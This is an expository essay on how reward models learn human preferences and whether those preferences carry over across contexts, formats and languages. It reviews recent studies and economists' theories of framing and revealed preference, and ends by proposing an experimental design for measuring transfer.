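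Under Borda, an option can beat every other one head to head and still lose, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known failure. Here it isn't obviously a failure, because B is never ranked last, while A is ranked last in 40% of contexts, so B may be a sensible compromise. But a developer who uses the standard formula gets this compromise without having chosen it.

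The rule also ignores how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose including the information leaves these users, who make up 80% of the total, one point worse off each and the other 20% ten points better off. Users then gain 1.2 points on average, but only 20% choose the answer that includes it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons alone. Ignoring how much a choice matters can sometimes be useful, since it also limits the influence of a minority with extreme demands.

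### Choosing among four answers

Pairwise data at least avoids a problem that Xu and colleagues found when training on sets of four answers, each with one short GPT-3.5 answer and three fuller GPT-4 answers. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases after training on pairs, but in less than half after training on the sets of four.

The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, telling it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time in both formats, so accuracy dropped because the reward model failed, not because preferences changed. Experiments with people rarely distinguish these two causes as clearly.

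Xu and colleagues also calculated when the ranking goes wrong, assuming two kinds of answer and people who are indifferent between answers of the same kind. Suppose 80% of an AI system's answers are of the more popular kind. If annotators choose among four answers, the reward model will score that kind lower than the other unless more than about 66% of annotators prefer it. If they choose between two, any majority is enough. The required majority grows as the popular kind becomes more common, because similar answers split its votes. An AI system that already writes mostly what people want is therefore more likely to produce misleading data.

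### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts an average, μ, and a spread, σ:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the same S-shaped curve as in the self-driving car model. A large spread suggests that how people judge the answer depends on something missing from the data.

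The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves, and attributed the rest to hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Another version, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since the second version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, the same value the first gave for the combined data, a developer can't treat any particular value as proof of hidden context.

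The spread of predicted scores can also make a reward model more cautious. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The new models did worse at first, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking replies by a score near the bottom of each predicted range lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. The new models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was about 66%, versus 68.2% for the standard model.

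The researchers already knew that annotators in this dataset had answered two different questions. A developer who finds a large spread in other data can tell that something is missing, but not whether the cause is the annotator, the format or carelessness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the average-and-spread model and evaluates it on four datasets that record how annotators' opinions were divided.

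### Telling the model the context

A developer who knows the context can give it to the reward model along with the answer. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, show that the model's error can then come from two places. It may guess the wrong context, or it may know the context and still misjudge the answers. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate. If *c* is the true context and $\hat c$ is the model's guess, then

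$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and a technical answer is worth two points more to her than a simple one. If the input identified her as a doctor, the reward model would estimate the difference at 1.5 points. Instead, it scores the answers as it would for a patient and estimates −1. Of the 3-point error, 0.5 comes from misestimating doctors' preferences and 2.5 from scoring for the wrong kind of reader. More comparisons from doctors would reduce only the 0.5-point error.

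To measure the smaller part on its own, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses which answer is better. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer is about vitamins and history if the user is a student in a nutrition class, but about sales if the student is in a business competition. Each example is paired with one that has the opposite verdict, so a model that ignores the context can't score above 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with no context, with a short criterion such as "considers the economic impact", and with a description of the user's situation.

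| Model | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after training on such examples | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

People agreed with the intended verdicts on 97 of 100 criterion examples and 95 of 100 situation examples, so the lower scores of models without the extra training are mostly due to the models' own errors. Working out what the situation called for was a bigger problem for them than what they had learned about judging essays. The extra training also improved accuracy on another team's dataset of system prompts, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

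Real users seldom describe their situation so clearly. When GPT-4 guessed a context for real conversations from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, using only the prompt and the two answers, the trained model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the choice.

A user's earlier choices may be a better source of information about their preferences. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers on behalf of each. The trained model matched 52.8% of these choices with no information about the user, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, and 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, which is close to the 80.3% it matched with the true profile. These gains are encouraging compared with the tiny ones from personal information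 in PRISM, but a simulated user who follows a written profile is probably much more consistent than a person.

These experiments test whether a model can follow a stated context, but not whether people's preferences change as the context implies, because nobody judged the same answers in both situations. Annotators also couldn't describe every influence on their choices. Someone who scored an answer 60 because the guidelines contained a sample score of 60 may not know that the sample influenced them.

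### Learning a stranger's taste from a few choices

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, offer a proof that examples of choices between two options are not enough for a reward model to infer a new person's taste without further training. They also show that recording how long people take to choose can help.

In the model, each person gives every feature of an answer a fixed weight and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula. For a single feature, such as whether the answer includes an example, the network estimates the person's weight θ from their balance of choices, which is the share of answers with the feature that they chose minus the share that they rejected.

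| True weight θ | Chooses the answer with the feature | Balance | Average time | Balance ÷ (2 × time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.12 | 4 |

The weight doubles from row to row, but the balance grows more and more slowly because it can't exceed 1. The network in the proof can only multiply the balance by a constant learned in training. If that constant is right for someone with a weight of 1, the network estimates the other two weights at about 1.6 and 2.1 instead of 2 and 4. More examples make the balance more precise but don't remove this error. When there are several features, the errors can distort the trade-offs between features.

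Response times solve this problem if people decide by gathering evidence until it clearly favours one option, because a strong preference then leads to a quick decision. As the last column shows, dividing the balance by twice the average time gives exactly the right weight, so a constant multiplier is enough.

Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from binary choices as fundamentally impossible, but they prove only that, for some populations, a simplified one-layer network will get some people's preferences wrong. The choices still contain the information. If a person picks the answer with the feature 98% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a weight of about 4. A network that could apply this formula would not have the problem. The practical case for response times is that they reveal strength of preference without dozens of similar choices.

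The experiments used GPT-2, a more realistic but small and old network. On simulated people unlike those in its training data, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 69.4% with choices alone, and from 90.5% to 87.5% with response times. The researchers had set every simulated person's weights, so these drops show a failure to adapt to a known difference in taste.

They also used real choices between foods by 42 people, some of whom they kept out of the training data. Given 16 of a new person's choices, GPT-2 predicted that person's other choices correctly 63.1% of the time from the choices alone and 70.5% when it also had response times. With only four choices, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. Nobody knows how often these people would have repeated their own choices, so the remaining errors could come from the model or from people choosing inconsistently.

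The kidney studies fit the theory too, since people took longer over the answers they gave less often. Response times are harder to interpret when people compare AI answers, because someone may be slow only because one answer is long. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

### What reward models learn from one dataset

Some of what a reward model learns is specific to how researchers put its training data together. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, which together contain about 195,000 pairs of answers. For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of the same small model on overlapping subsets, so that 20 copies had seen any given pair and five had not. They measured memorization as the difference between the probabilities that the two groups gave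 to the answer the person had preferred.

Reward models that get a pair of answers right without having trained on it have learned something general, but if only the models trained on that pair get it right, they have memorized it. To find out which pairs fell into each group, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every answer for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added what the datasets recorded about the users.

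PRISM contains answers from 21 AI systems, and the system that wrote an answer was one of the strongest influences on the reward models' scores. The reward models did not receive the systems' names but apparently recognized their styles. They generally scored some systems' answers higher, and had to memorize the cases where someone preferred an answer from a less popular system. This shortcut works within PRISM because people did tend to like the systems that the reward models favoured, but it may stop working on answers from a new system.

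In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics, and they suspect that the models memorized signs of the second round of recruitment, when almost all of these people joined. Because so few of them joined in another round, the data can't rule out that they had different tastes.

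The models also learned to score longer answers and answers that comply with the request more highly, but applied this too widely. They had to memorize the exceptions, including cases where someone preferred a one-word reply. Memorization was strongest where people had rated one answer far above the other, although an ideal model would learn a general rule for such easy cases. These results are correlational and come from a one-billion-parameter model, but a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

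The study can't fully separate a model's failures from differences between people, because the unseen pairs came from unseen users. Someone who prefers one-word replies may have an unusual taste that no model could predict from the prompt. In PRISM, some pairs were only moderately predictable even for models that had trained on them. These pairs often concerned divisive political topics, where the preferred answer depends on the user's views.

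In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one of three helpfulness datasets and tested them on the other two, then did the same for harmlessness. A small "teacher" model learns from human labels, then labels new pairs to train a larger "student". A student that beats its teacher on familiar data may not do so on other datasets. One student, trained with the researchers' method for improving transfer, beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 4.69 on another, but was 2.61 points worse on the third.

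The method penalizes the student when its internal state moves too far from where it was before training, to try to preserve its general knowledge. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, so some failures of transfer evidently come from the way developers train the model. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers, annotators and instructions. If one group of annotators valued thoroughness and another valued brevity, a model that accurately learned the first group's preferences should do badly on the second group's data. Le and colleagues could rule out this explanation only if both groups had judged some of the same pairs of answers.

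### Following a request for a different style

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids that ambiguity by stating the desired style in the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four AI-written answers that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. AI models also wrote a prompt to suit each answer, with three wordings of each prompt. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model has to give the highest score to the answer that fits the prompt.

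Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The table shows the two that did best and, for comparison, two imaginary models. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which a model ranked all four answers in the same order for all three wordings.

| Model | Best of four | Pairs | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Ignores the prompt | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the answers | 49.27 | 69.77 | 16.34 |
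| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49.16 | 69.97 | 57.95 |

The best accuracy was 49.27%, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance, so the models do respond to the requested style, but even the best was wrong about half the time. Qwen, a general chatbot prompted to act as a judge, rarely gave the same ranking when the wording changed. Skywork, which gives each answer a single score, was much more consistent and almost as accurate. Consistency is useful only if the rankings are also accurate, since a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

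No person supplied a preference in this test, so a change in someone's preference can't explain the errors. The models were wrong, unless the intended answer was not the best fit. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the examples by hand but report no human score, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. Most of the 24 models were small and public, and the strongest current systems could do considerably better.

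### Matters of taste

The cause of errors is harder to establish when the judgements come from human experts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing texts with factual or serious grammatical errors. Four standard reward models picked the experts' favourite only 52.7% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Writing out reasoning before scoring doesn't reliably solve the problem. One model that did this reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, but two others scored only 50% to 63%.

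The 52.7% figure is less informative than it looks. One of the four models was built for mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. More importantly, the 11 experts had spent eight hours learning a shared standard that rewarded originality and style. A reward model that had accurately learned what ordinary readers enjoy could often disagree with the experts, and the benchmark would count every disagreement as an error.

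*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compared seven reward models on two benchmarks. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on subjective everyday requests. The paper proposes that the top scores are lower on subjective requests because people split roughly 70 to 30 on them. If so, a model with no information about the user could not do much better than 70%. Another possible explanation is that the models share a weakness. Only repeated judgements of the same answers could show which explanation is right.

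*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tries to rule out noisy data as the cause of reward models' errors. The best reward model reached 75.94%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 100% when also given a list of what each user wanted. This shows that the correct answers are clear from the lists, and that reward models fail to infer them. These scores don't show that the users would choose the same answers again, or in another format.

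### Transfer between tasks and languages

Reward models transfer better when the right answer stays the same. *Themis* (2026) found that training a reward model on one programming language helped it judge code in others. Python and Java each helped most with languages that handle data types as they do, and training on all the languages together worked best. Whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on who reads it, so preferences have little room to change.

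Adding written reasoning can also help. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that a standard reward model fits its training data well but does worse on other datasets. A version that also learned to produce reasoning scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether models notice small differences in content without being misled by style.

The gains are smaller for open-ended tasks. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) trained specialist reward models in three areas and combined their skills in one model. On general chat, which that training did not cover, the combined model scored 60.98%, up from 59.43% before training. On creative writing, it scored 5.3 points higher than a model trained on all three areas at once when choosing the best of several answers, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pairs. Both models had to match the same human or AI verdicts, so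 the reversal reflects the form of the test rather than a difference between the judges' tastes.

The most encouraging results come from applying reward models to new human languages. *Relic* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which reward models trained on English preferences often worked in other languages without further training, probably because the underlying language models already knew those languages. But its own experiments found them unreliable in Indian languages with little training text. Newer models do better. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was right about half the time on requests for different styles, beat the earlier models on a benchmark in 23 languages other than English.

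That benchmark consists of translated prompts and answers, and a model scores a point when it picks the translation of the answer the original annotators preferred. If it picks correctly in English but not in Hindi, the model has very probably made an error, because the content is the same. But the design assumes that Hindi speakers would make the same choice as the original annotators. For example, if Hindi speakers preferred a more formal answer, a model that had learned this would score lower than one that applied English speakers' taste everywhere.

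## Which answer should count when contexts disagree

When people rank two answers one way in one context and the other way in another, a developer has to decide which ranking should count. Better training can't settle that, although it can fix a reward model that misjudges answers in a new setting. Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy makes those people better off, and most proposals for solving it come from them.

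### Good reasons for a choice to change

Some choices change with the context for good reasons. In an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a restaurant customer picks chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it makes sense if the customer takes the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen can probably cook a good steak.

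Annotators can learn from the other options in the same way. Suppose an AI system gives the dose of a medicine as 400 mg in one answer and advises asking a pharmacist in another. An annotator who sees only these two answers may prefer the first. If a third answer from the same system gives the dose as 4,000 mg, the annotator has reason to distrust the 400 mg figure and prefer the answer that advises asking a pharmacist.

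Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond by including such norms in the definition of a rational choice. A developer could similarly record the rules that annotators followed. Without that record, the HelpSteer2 rule of breaking ties in favour of shorter answers could look like a preference for brevity.

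A developer therefore has to separate changes in what people are judging from changes in how they are asked. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. A number the person happened to see before choosing, or the moment when they chose, belongs to the act of choosing, and economists often call such a feature a frame.

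The user is still a doctor or a patient when a developer picks an answer for them, so that information belongs with the answer being judged. The 1–7 scale and the rival answer are frames because they appear only on the annotator's screen. But the test doesn't show which frame is the better guide. Although the user never sees the rival answer, it may help the annotator spot a missing warning that the user needs.

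### Comparisons that hold in every format

Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for cases where a person's choices differ between frames. The rule counts option A as better for the person than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any frame that the analyst accepts as a guide. If the person chooses A in some of those frames and B in others, the rule leaves the two unranked.

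Suppose one person judges three AI answers in three formats, with these results:

| Format | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored one at a time | A | B | C |
| Compared in pairs | B | A | C |
| Judged again a week later | A | C | B |

A beats C in every format, so the developer can train on that comparison. A beats B in two formats but loses in the other, and B beats C in two but loses in the other, so neither comparison counts. The developer learns that C is a poor choice when A is available, but not how B compares with either.

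The ranking never overrules a choice the person made in an accepted frame. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs or the same ones. They also prove that the ranking can't contain a cycle, but only if the data include choices from larger sets as well as from pairs. When a preference dataset contains only pairs, the ranking reproduces any cycle in the person's choices.

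The rule also works for trade-offs, such as the one between the unpleasant drink and the noise. If the starting question could move one person's limit from 82 to 162 seconds of noise, the rule would rank 60 seconds of noise above the drink and 200 seconds below it, but leave 120 seconds unranked. The unranked range shrinks as the effect of the starting question gets smaller.

The result depends heavily on which frames the developer accepts. Excluding a frame can add comparisons to the ranking but never remove any. If the person had forgotten the answers after a week, for example, the developer could drop that format, and B would rank above C. Bernheim and Rangel accept this kind of reason for excluding a frame. They imagine someone who chooses one option after hearing a description and another after reading part of it in a dark room. Evidence that the person couldn't see the text justifies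 ignoring the second choice.

They are more doubtful about following whichever answer a person gives most often, because people may judge best in a rare situation. A chatbot company might have millions of thumbs-up ratings and only a few hundred considered judgements, but being more numerous doesn't make the ratings a better guide. Asking people which of their own answers should count doesn't settle the matter either, because their reply can also depend on how and when they are asked, and it may conflict with their other answers.

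The rule is also hard to apply to real annotators, because it requires that someone *never* choose the worse option. One misclick would remove a comparison, and in the three-day retest people changed their favourite answer about a third of the time. A developer would have to estimate how often each person chooses each answer in each format, and then decide how large a majority to require. Even then, the rule would not correct mistakes that people make in every format. If annotators always choose a false answer because it is more fluent than the true one, the rule ranks the false answer higher.

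### Learning from people whom the frame does not move

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use the people whose choices stay the same across frames. Their method works even when each person answers only once, provided people are randomly assigned to frames.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A under one frame and 40% choose it under another. If the first frame can only push people towards A, everyone who chooses A under the second would also have chosen it under the first. So 40% always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 40% who choose B under the first frame always choose B. The remaining 20% follow the frame. Among people who choose consistently, the share who prefer A is

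$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + (1 - 0.60)} = 0.50$$

From this, the developer can't yet tell which answer the 20% prefer. Anywhere from none to all of them could prefer A, so between 40% and 60% of all annotators do. To conclude that the whole group is evenly split, the developer has to assume that whether people follow the frame is unrelated to which answer they prefer.

These conclusions also depend on each frame pushing everyone in the same direction. If some people do the opposite of what a frame encourages, the same figures could arise even if nobody chose consistently. For example, 60% of people might choose A only under the first frame, and the other 40% only under the second. We then couldn't tell from the data how many people prefer A. This is a serious worry for AI answers, because seeing two answers together could make some annotators notice what the short one leaves out and others notice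 how much the long one repeats.

Random answers also get counted as steady support. If a fifth of annotators choose between A and B at random, half of them choose A under each frame, and the method counts them as ten percentage points of steady support for each answer. Repeating some questions in the same format would reveal the random answering.

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Assuming that automatic enrolment made nobody less likely to join, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice either way, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. Averaging the two participation rates would give 67.5%. A developer who pools two formats in equal amounts takes the same kind of average, which pulls the result towards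 50%.

The employees who followed the default probably had different preferences from the rest. The highest-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely than the lowest-paid to choose consistently, and among consistent choosers, the highest-paid were about 41 points more likely than the lowest-paid to prefer joining. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of those who followed the default preferred to join. The estimate was 56% under a different model, in which people stick with the default when little is at stake for them.

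In the early gambling experiment, when students' choices and prices agreed, they favoured the long shot about 84% of the time. Extending that figure to everyone could be badly wrong, because students overall chose the long shot less than half the time. If inflated prices for the long shot caused most of the reversals, most of the students who reversed preferred the safe bet.

A better way to learn what people who follow the frame prefer is to help some of them choose consistently. In the 60/40 example, suppose the developer randomly gives half the annotators more time, and the shares of them choosing A under the two frames become 47% and 42%. Now 42% always choose A, 53% always choose B and only 5% follow the frame. The extra time made another 15% consistent, 2% choosing A and 13% choosing B. Between 42% and 47% therefore prefer A, so most prefer B, even though the people who were consistent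 without extra time were evenly split.

This calculation assumes that extra time helps people choose what they already preferred. If they instead use it to construct a preference, the extra time changes what the developer is measuring.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the assumption that people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices. They use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what someone would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that these attempts treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think this agent exists.

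They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find his "true" preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he cannot calculate how much health a given amount of pleasure is worth. If reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no mistake by following his inclination towards whichever food is displayed more prominently.

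SuperReasoner could decide to be consistent and choose fruit every time, but that would be a new decision that Joe has not already made. Similarly, a flawless annotator might still prefer the ornate goldfish poem when comparing the two and the plain one when reading each alone.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product under complicated tariffs, customers who pick a more expensive one have failed to get what they wanted. Unlike in the disputed cases, anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking the customers. The answer to the question about South Africa's president can also be checked without asking people what they prefer.

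The objection is strongest against the claim that the 20% who follow the frame have hidden preferences like everyone else's, and weaker against the result for consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference can stop at that result. Bernheim and Rangel also avoid claiming that a true preference exists. Infante and colleagues reply that Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule is of little help until the analyst deletes suspect choices, and that deleting them is a form of purification. But some deletions don't require assuming an inner rational agent. For example, a developer can discard an annotator's judgement if half an answer failed to load on the annotator's screen.

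In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification more broadly. He bases it on structural rationality, roughly how well a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that this requires no inner rational agent. This avoids the doubtful psychological assumption, but conflicting answers can often be reconciled in more than one way. Someone who prefers the ornate poem in one format and the plain one in another could become consistent by giving up either preference.

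### Judging how people build a preference

If people have no finished preference to find, a developer can still ask whether they had a good way of forming one. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. They propose a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct their answers.

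The idea has a practical origin in environmental policy, where governments have used surveys to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as cleaner air, by asking people how much they would pay for them. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, found that people favoured improvements to consumer goods when asked how much they would pay, but improvements to air quality when asked to choose. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that the usual surveys are too demanding. They propose helping people structure their values with methods from decision analysis, which break a difficult judgement into parts.

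For AI answers, an annotator might first decide how much accuracy, completeness and ease of reading matter for the question, then score each answer on each quality:

| | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 90 | 90 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 60 | 90 |
| Ease of reading | 0.2 | 90 | 40 |
| Weighted total | | 81 | 80 |

If the annotator had quickly picked B, the totals give them a reason to reconsider. They might decide that completeness deserves more weight, or that they had overlooked how hard B is to read. Either way, the developer learns that the verdict depends on a close trade-off between completeness and ease of reading, which a single click on B would not reveal.

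This method has its own framing effects. Whoever writes the list of qualities influences the result, and listing "warmth" and "politeness" separately could give tone twice the weight of a single entry. A long procedure can also teach people the developer's values, as when researchers trained people to judge delivery routes by a rule that some of them only half accepted. Annotators could suggest their own qualities, see the totals before finalizing their verdict, and say afterwards whether they accept the method. This would not prove that the result was their true preference, but it would give the developer better grounds for using it than a quick click does.

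Payne and colleagues also stress that the right code depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. To predict which reply a hurried user will like, someone should measure hurried reactions, including their faults. But someone deciding how a medical chatbot ought to answer has reason to prefer careful judgements, even if few users would think that carefully about a reply. A single reward model can't serve both purposes when hurried and careful judgements disagree.

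### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should be aligned with preferences at all. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that consistency alone doesn't make a preference acceptable. In their view, developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

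People already treat many professions this way. A pharmacist has to mention a dangerous interaction between two medicines even if the customer would prefer a shorter conversation. For a chatbot with a similar role, an answer without the warning would fail, even if annotators preferred it in both pairwise comparisons and separate scores. The German guidelines for self-driving cars, which reject distinctions by age, work like this too.

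A standard can therefore settle some disagreements between formats without establishing what anyone prefers. It can't settle them all, because both goldfish poems would meet any reasonable standard for a poetry assistant. Agreeing on standards also means asking people what they want, and their answers again depend on the wording and the available options, as they did in the dispute about self-driving cars. Negotiation has one advantage over a click, because participants can ask for a missing option and object to how the question is framed.

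### What one set of rankings would permit

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairwise rankings, all collected on the same web page, in which annotators picked the longer answer 70% of the time. All of these positions allow the developer to predict what similar annotators would pick on that page. They differ on using the rankings to decide what users should read.

On Sen's view, the developer first needs to know what the annotators were trying to do. If they had instructions to reward thoroughness, the 70% is evidence about thoroughness. The developer could then use it for a research assistant but couldn't assume it holds for a chat companion.

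Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the developer could use an individual's consistent rankings if pairwise comparison were the only format worth accepting, but would have to justify excluding other formats. If other formats also count, the rankings are only provisional, and judgements in those formats could eliminate many of them. For pairs that remain unranked, the developer can decide on other grounds, such as cost, or let users choose the length of replies.

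Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, even one format gives some information about people's preferences. If seeing answers side by side can only push people towards longer ones, the 30% of judgements that favoured the shorter answer were made despite that push. At least 30% of the judgements would then reflect a real preference for brevity, and at most 70% a real preference for length. To narrow that range, the developer would need judgements in a second format from randomly assigned annotators.

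A developer persuaded by Infante and colleagues could still train on the rankings but shouldn't describe the scores as what users truly want. A developer following a building code could rely on the rankings if annotators had enough time and information, and would otherwise collect more careful rankings. Both views allow people's answers to change as they learn, whether they discover an existing preference or form a new one.

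Under role-based standards, the developer would first remove answers that fail the standard, such as those missing a warning, and use the rankings only to choose among the rest. This position is the easiest to combine with the others. A medical chatbot could apply fixed standards to safety, careful judgements to the balance between detail and clarity, and each user's own choice to tone. The developer would then use the 10,000 rankings only for decisions where it could defend how the rankings were collected.

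## How to test whether a reward model carries over between contexts

A developer needs to know how well the 10,000 rankings predict people's judgements in other contexts, whichever of these positions they accept. Comparisons like the one by Bansal and colleagues leave this unclear because they can't separate the effect of format from ordinary disagreement. A better test would have the same people judge the same AI answers in at least two formats, on at least two occasions and for several tasks. The developer would then train a reward model on each set of judgements and test it on all the others.

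### Four sessions a week apart

Suppose 200 people judge medical advice and short poems. In the comparison format, they see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the scoring format, they see the same answers one at a time, in random order, and score each from 0 to 100. The developer then checks which answer in each pair got the higher score. A 100-point scale should keep ties rare, and the developer can count any ties separately from reversals.

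Half the participants compare pairs of poems in the first two sessions and score the poems in the last two, and the other half do the opposite. The sessions are a week apart, so everyone has a retest, a change of format and another retest, each after the same gap. If people agree with themselves less often across the change of format than in the retests, the passage of time probably doesn't explain the difference. The two groups use the formats in opposite orders because someone who has compared two poems may remember the comparison when scoring them later.

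If each person judges 30 pairs per task from a pool of 1,500, four people will judge each pair, giving 6,000 judgments per format, task and occasion. Every reward model should train on the same number of pairs, or some will do better just because they had more data. The developer should also keep the same test prompts out of every model's training data. Otherwise, the scoring test could include poems that a model was already trained on as comparisons, and the model could do well by memorizing them.

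### How much disagreement comes from the format

Suppose that people favour the same poem in 82% of retests, but in only 70% of cases when the format changes. To estimate how many preferences reversed, assume that everyone has a definite preference in each format and reports the wrong poem with probability *e*, independently each time. Two answers in the same format match if both are right or both are wrong:

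$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.82$$

This gives an *e* of 0.10, so each answer is wrong 10% of the time. Now let *d* be the share of pairs where the preference reverses between formats. If the preference stays the same, the two answers match 82% of the time. If it reverses, they match only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. Therefore

$$0.82(1-d) + 0.18d = 0.82 - 0.64d = 0.70$$

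and *d* is about 0.19. On these assumptions, about 19% of preferences reverse between formats.

A reward model that had learned every preference in the comparison format would score 90% on comparisons, the noise ceiling, because 10% of the recorded choices are wrong. On verdicts from the scoring format, the same model would be right 90% of the time where preferences stayed the same and 10% of the time where they reversed, or 75% overall. The drop from 90% to 75% is due to people's preferences reversing between formats, and any further drop is due to the model.

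Real reward models make mistakes in both formats. One that scores 80% on comparisons has learned the underlying preference for 87.5% of pairs. If its mistakes are unrelated to which preferences reverse, it should score about 69% in the scoring format. If none of its mistakes are on pairs where preferences reverse, it will score only 65%. This could happen if it had learned little except that people comparing poems favour long ones. But if all its mistakes are on pairs where preferences reverse, it will score 85%. That is ten points more than the perfect model of comparisons, so becoming more accurate in the training format can make a reward model less accurate in another.

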